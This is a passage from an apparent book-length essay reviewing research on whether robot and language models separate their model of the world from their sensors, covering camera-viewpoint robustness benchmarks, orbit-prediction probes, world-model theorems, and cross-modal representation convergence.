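A more direct test of separation is to change the sensor while keeping the environment the same. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) describes a joint-embedding model trained on large amounts of video. Its developers then trained a predictor of about 300 million parameters on less than 62 hours of robot recordings. Robot arms using the model in two labs absent from the training data picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of trials, and a box in 65%.

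The robot's commands are defined relative to its own axes, so the model has to infer from the image which way "forward" points. If the robot's base is out of view, the image doesn't determine that direction. The developers tried camera positions by hand until they found one that worked in all their experiments. They also found that the model performed worse when they trained it on both left and right cameras without giving it the cameras' positions.

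*V-JEPA 2* reports that its model's inferred axes turned with the camera as it moved around the robot. This error grows almost linearly with the camera's angle, so rotating the commands can correct it. If the axes are off by 30°, a 10 cm movement ends about 5 cm from its predicted endpoint. Even if the model has learned accurately what happens when a hand moves, its predictions still depend on an assumption about the camera.

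Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, tested vision-language-action models, which turn camera pictures and a written instruction directly into motor commands. The tests used a simulated robot arm. The researchers moved the outside camera up to twice as far away, shifted it around the scene by 15° to 75°, or turned it by 2° to 10°. They also changed other things, such as the background. The table gives the percentage of successful attempts:

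| Model | Original scene | Changed camera | Changed background |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 25.3 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 92.4 |
| OpenVLA-OFT, outside camera only | 95.3 | 16.8 | 92.5 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 78.5 |
| π0-fast | 85.5 | 66.4 | 67.7 |
| WorldVLA | 79.1 | 0.3 | 14.5 |

Fei and colleagues call these changes modest, though that word describes a 2° turn better than a 75° shift. Still, a person watching the robot from a different chair could easily say where the cup is.

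A wrist camera helps a robot cope when someone moves the outside camera, because the wrist camera's position relative to the hand stays the same. Three models with wrist cameras still succeeded in 43% to 67% of attempts when the researchers blacked out the outside view. Success after the outside camera moves therefore doesn't show that a model has interpreted the new view.

Fei and colleagues then trained a version of OpenVLA-OFT on more than 20,000 recordings with varied cameras, lighting and layouts. Its success rate when the camera changed rose from 55.6% to 92.8%. The paper describes this as 37.2 points better than the next best model, but that is the gain over the model's starting score. π0-fast had reached 65.1%. When the arm started in an unfamiliar pose, the same training raised success only from 21.7% to 30.3%.

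Varied training can make a network reliable across a range of cameras without giving it anything like a separate model of the camera. The same automated pipeline produced the training and test changes, so we can't infer from the 92.8% result how the network would perform with a fisheye lens or a camera on the ceiling. These systems also choose actions directly, so a failure could come from the choice of action even if the network had represented the scene correctly.

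### Systems that adapt to a new camera

The problem persisted in 2026, and it was worse the farther the camera moved. *VLA-ZO* (2026) tested the newer model π0.5 before any adaptation and found success rates of 86% for small changes of viewpoint, 51% for intermediate ones and 7% for the largest. OpenVLA-OFT showed a similar pattern, with 80%, 51% and 17%.

Robustness to other changes doesn't make a model robust to changes of viewpoint. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) ranked fourth of fourteen on LIBERO-Plus overall and performed well when the background changed, but its success rate fell to 9.8% when the camera moved. *ΔWAM* (2026) reports 96.2% success from unfamiliar starting poses but states that its method alone doesn't resolve changes of viewpoint.

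One remedy is to show the network the same state from two cameras and train it to choose the same action for both. *Cross-View Action Consistency for Camera-Robust Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) compares this with simpler kinds of training. The starting model, which had seen only images from the usual camera, succeeded in 16.8% of attempts with changed cameras. Adding images from other cameras raised this to 74.7%. Training on pairs of views of the same state gave 79.8%, and also requiring the same action for both views gave 87.2%. Success with the usual camera was 94.2%, so the gain did not reduce success there. The pairs give the network the information that two streams of readings come from the same world.

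Another approach builds the separation into the system. The network in *From Fixed to Free Cameras* (2026) predicts a movement relative to the camera and, separately, the camera's position and orientation relative to the robot. It makes both predictions from ordinary colour images, without camera calibration. A fixed geometric formula combines the two into a command. If the camera moves, only the second prediction has to change. *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026) also expresses actions in a local frame that depends on the image, and reports 69.7% success on LIBERO-Plus with changed cameras.

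*AnyCamVLA* (2026) adapts to a new camera without retraining, but it needs the lens parameters and positions of both the old and the new camera. A factory can measure these once during installation. If a household robot's camera gets knocked sideways, the robot would have to detect the change before it could measure the new position.

The robot in *Self-Calibrating Vision-Agent-Action* (2026) takes the measurements itself before it starts work. It sends small commands Δu through each motor channel and records how far its hand moves:

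Δx ≈ J Δu

The matrix J describes how commands move the hand. If a command of 1 on the first channel moves the hand 2 cm to the left, the robot can use J to work out which command moves it 5 cm. It then watches its own fingertips in several poses and estimates the focal length, the principal point and the camera's position relative to its base. This is close to a textbook separation of dynamics from sensor, and a few test movements supply the axes that V-JEPA 2 could not infer from the picture alone. However, the robot assumes its joint sensors are accurate while it does this, and its designers chose the pinhole camera model in advance, so it doesn't have to discover how a camera forms images.

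### Blur, noise and compression

A moved camera usually leaves most of the information in the picture, but other faults destroy some of it. In *Image Quality Assessment for Embodied AI*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2026) applied 30 kinds of distortion, such as blur, noise and compression, to 1,230 pictures of robot tasks. They gave the distorted pictures to 15 vision-language models, which described what to do, and to 15 vision-language-action models, which output movements.

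Distortion changed the commanded rotation of the hand most, its position less, and the gripper opening least. Lens blur mainly affected the models that describe pictures, while noise that scales with brightness mainly affected the action models. The correlation between two action models' rankings of the distorted pictures averaged only about 0.25, so a picture that one robot can use may be nearly useless to another.

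These scores measure how closely a model's output for the distorted picture matches its output for the clean one. A model that ignored its camera would get a perfect score, and a model that was wrong about both pictures could also score well. About 1,500 trials with a real robot arm provide a partial check, in which the action models' scores had a rank correlation of 0.67 with the arm's performance, compared with 0.45 for the description scores. Small differences sometimes had large effects. In one case, a slightly altered path made the gripper hit a cup on its way to a bowl.

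### Predicting orbits without Newton's law

Even a learner with a nearly perfect sensor can predict well without learning the underlying mechanics. In 2025, Keyon Vafa and colleagues tested this by training a transformer, the kind of network behind modern language models, on planet positions in simulated solar systems. It predicted new orbits with an R² above 0.999.

They then trained it further on a small sample of gravitational forces and asked it to predict the rest. Newton's law gives the force between two bodies as

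F = G m₁m₂/r²

where m₁ and m₂ are their masses and r is the distance between them. A network that had organized its knowledge around this law should need few examples to extend it. Instead, its predicted forces were poor. When the researchers searched for a formula that fitted them, they got nonsensical expressions, and different ones for different samples of solar systems.

Their general method, the *inductive bias probe*, gives a trained network many small new tasks whose answers depend only on the true state. If two histories lead to the same state, the network should give the same answer for both on each task. On the board game Othello, networks instead tended to treat two boards alike if they allowed the same legal next moves, even when the pieces differed. This resembles stopping the test for observability after its first round.

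Despite the orbit result, the network may have had some model of its world. An ellipse fitted to past positions predicts a lone planet's path as well as a calculation from forces does, and Kepler described the ellipses decades before Newton explained them. Because the network could predict orbits without using forces, predicting forces from a few examples is a demanding test.

In 2026, Ziming Liu and colleagues found that modest changes to the network greatly changed what it learned. When they had it predict continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, its internal states came to contain the parameters of the ellipse. When they also limited it to the most recent positions, it developed representations of the force. Both descriptions fit the data, and the architecture determined which one the network learned. A planet's latest positions and velocity are enough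 to calculate its next step, so a network without the longer history has to rely on something like local mechanics.

### Does competence require a world model?

Jonathan Richens, Tom Everitt and David Abel proved in 2025 that an agent must contain a model of its environment if it reliably achieves a wide enough range of goals that take many steps. They showed that someone who can set the agent's goals and watch its actions can work out the probability that each action leads to each next state.

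Suppose that pulling a lever opens a drawer 70% of the time. A questioner gives an agent 100 pulls and a choice of two goals, either that the drawer opens at most 60 times or that it opens more than 60 times. The questioner arranges the goals so that the agent's first action shows which one it chose. A competent agent chooses more than 60. If the dividing line is 80, it chooses at most 80. The questioner can estimate the probability by finding the dividing line at which the agent's choice switches, which is near 70. Goals that span more pulls give more precise estimates. This method is not guaranteed to work for an agent that is competent only at immediate goals.

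The theorem is consistent with TD-MPC2's high rewards and poor predictions. It applies to agents that are competent across many goals, whereas each TD-MPC2 controller had learned a single task. It also doesn't specify where in the agent the knowledge is, so the knowledge could be in the controller even if the explicit prediction rule is poor.

But the theorem assumes that the agent sees the state of its environment, that there are finitely many states, and that the agent can get from any state to any other. If the agent sees the world through an invertible sensor, each reading corresponds to one state, so the proof also works with readings in place of states. The theorem then guarantees only a rule for how readings follow one another. For the elbow with the curved dial, that is the fused rule that fails when a technician changes the dial. A very capable agent could therefore have a world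 model in the theorem's sense without having separated the world from its sensor.

If the sensor loses information, the agent's whole history could serve as the state. But histories never repeat, so the agent can't return to an earlier one, and the proof fails. In some worlds, such as the ring of four rooms, a few groups of histories can serve as the states instead, and the theorem might apply to those groups. It would still describe only distinctions that show up in the readings.

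### Text as an indirect sensor

People act as the sensor for a language model that learns only from text. They perceive the world, decide what is worth mentioning and put it into words. This observation map loses a lot of information about the world, but it preserves more than one might expect.

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the arrangement of colour words in text-only models' internal representations with a standard colour space in which distances approximate how different two colours look to people. The two arrangements corresponded significantly, and more closely for warm colours than for cool ones.

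In 2023, Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained linear probes to read the latitude and longitude of places from the internal states of Llama 2, a language model. For places around the world, the best R² was about 0.91. Accuracy dropped when they left whole countries out of the probe's training data, and the probe then put those countries in roughly the right direction but often at the wrong distance. A probe trained on most of the map can evidently learn some of the geography from its training data, although it couldn't do so if the model had no information about where places are.

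This geography probably comes in part from people's tendency to mention nearby places together. Pierce and Kuipers's robot worked out the layout of its ring of distance sensors in much the same way. Text has the advantage of also containing explicit statements about the world, such as coordinates, train times and descriptions of which places lie north of others.

Text seems to contain less information about bodily experience. In a 2025 study in *Nature Human Behaviour*, Qihui Xu and colleagues compared people's and language models' ratings of about 4,400 concepts. People had rated each word on qualities such as how pleasant it is, how strongly they experience it through each sense, and how much they experience it by moving each part of the body. The models rated the words on the same scales. Their ratings matched people's best on qualities that have little to do with the senses, less well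 on sensory qualities, and least on movement. Models also trained on pictures matched people's ratings better on visual qualities.

Ratings are a poor measure of whether text contains the missing information. A model could learn from text which muscles a kick uses and how a kicked ball moves, and still give a rating that differs from the human average. The models with visual training also differed from the others in size and other respects, so the visual training may not account for the whole improvement.

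An earlier study by Raja Marjieh and colleagues found that models agreed better with people on narrower questions. They asked GPT models how similar two colours, sounds or tastes are, and the answers correlated with human judgments in all six domains tested. The answers also reproduced the colour wheel and the spiral of musical pitch, in which notes an octave apart lie close together. In that study, GPT-4's visual training gave it no special advantage with colours. Similarities between colours or notes may be easier to find in text than the feel of a movement, which people rarely describe because their readers already know it.

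### Do models with different sensors converge?

Models trained on images and models trained on text might develop similar internal representations because both kinds of data come from the same world. Minyoung Huh and colleagues called this the *Platonic representation hypothesis* in 2024. They argued that as models improve, they converge on a shared statistical model of the reality behind their data.

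Huh and colleagues' main test used about 1,000 pictures with captions. For each picture, they listed the ten pictures that a vision model represents most similarly and the ten captions that a language model represents most similarly to the picture's own caption. The score is the fraction of the listed captions that belong to the listed pictures, so two matches give 0.2. Chance would give about 0.01. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to agree more with vision models, but the highest score was only about 0.16. Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining difference is noise or a real disagreement.

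Their theoretical argument assumes that observations are invertible, so that a picture and a sentence each contain everything about the underlying events. They acknowledge that this is unrealistic. A photograph of a soup doesn't show how it tastes, and a sentence about the soup won't record the position of every carrot.

In 2025, Rishi Jha and colleagues reported stronger evidence for models of the same kind. Their method learned to translate one text model's encodings into another's without any examples of the same text encoded by both. This can work only if the two sets of encodings have nearly the same shape, just as one can match two unlabelled maps of the same coastline. The translated encodings had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct ones, where 1 means the same direction. But all the models learned from text, so the result is better evidence about different learners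 than about different sensors.

Two studies from 2026 question the evidence for convergence across sensors. In one, Fabian Gröger and colleagues found that common similarity measures rise with network size even when there is no real relationship. After they corrected for this, most of the apparent convergence in overall structure disappeared. The models still matched on which items are neighbours, but not on how far apart those neighbours are.

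Sophia Koepke and colleagues found that even this agreement weakens in larger collections. Among 1,000 pictures, the nearest neighbours of a photograph of a spaniel may be other dogs, so those found by a vision model and a language model can easily match. Among millions, there are thousands of spaniels, so the neighbours match only if both models also capture pose, lighting and setting in the same way, which they mostly don't.

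I think the critics currently have the stronger argument. The passive Gaussian theorem guarantees that two successful learners agree up to a rotation, which preserves every distance. Agreement only about which items are roughly close together is much weaker. Even strong agreement could come from a shared source, as in the storeroom door example, where several sensors took their signal from one relay. People choose what to photograph and also write the captions, so a vision model and a language model could agree closely about what people notice while both miss what people leave out.
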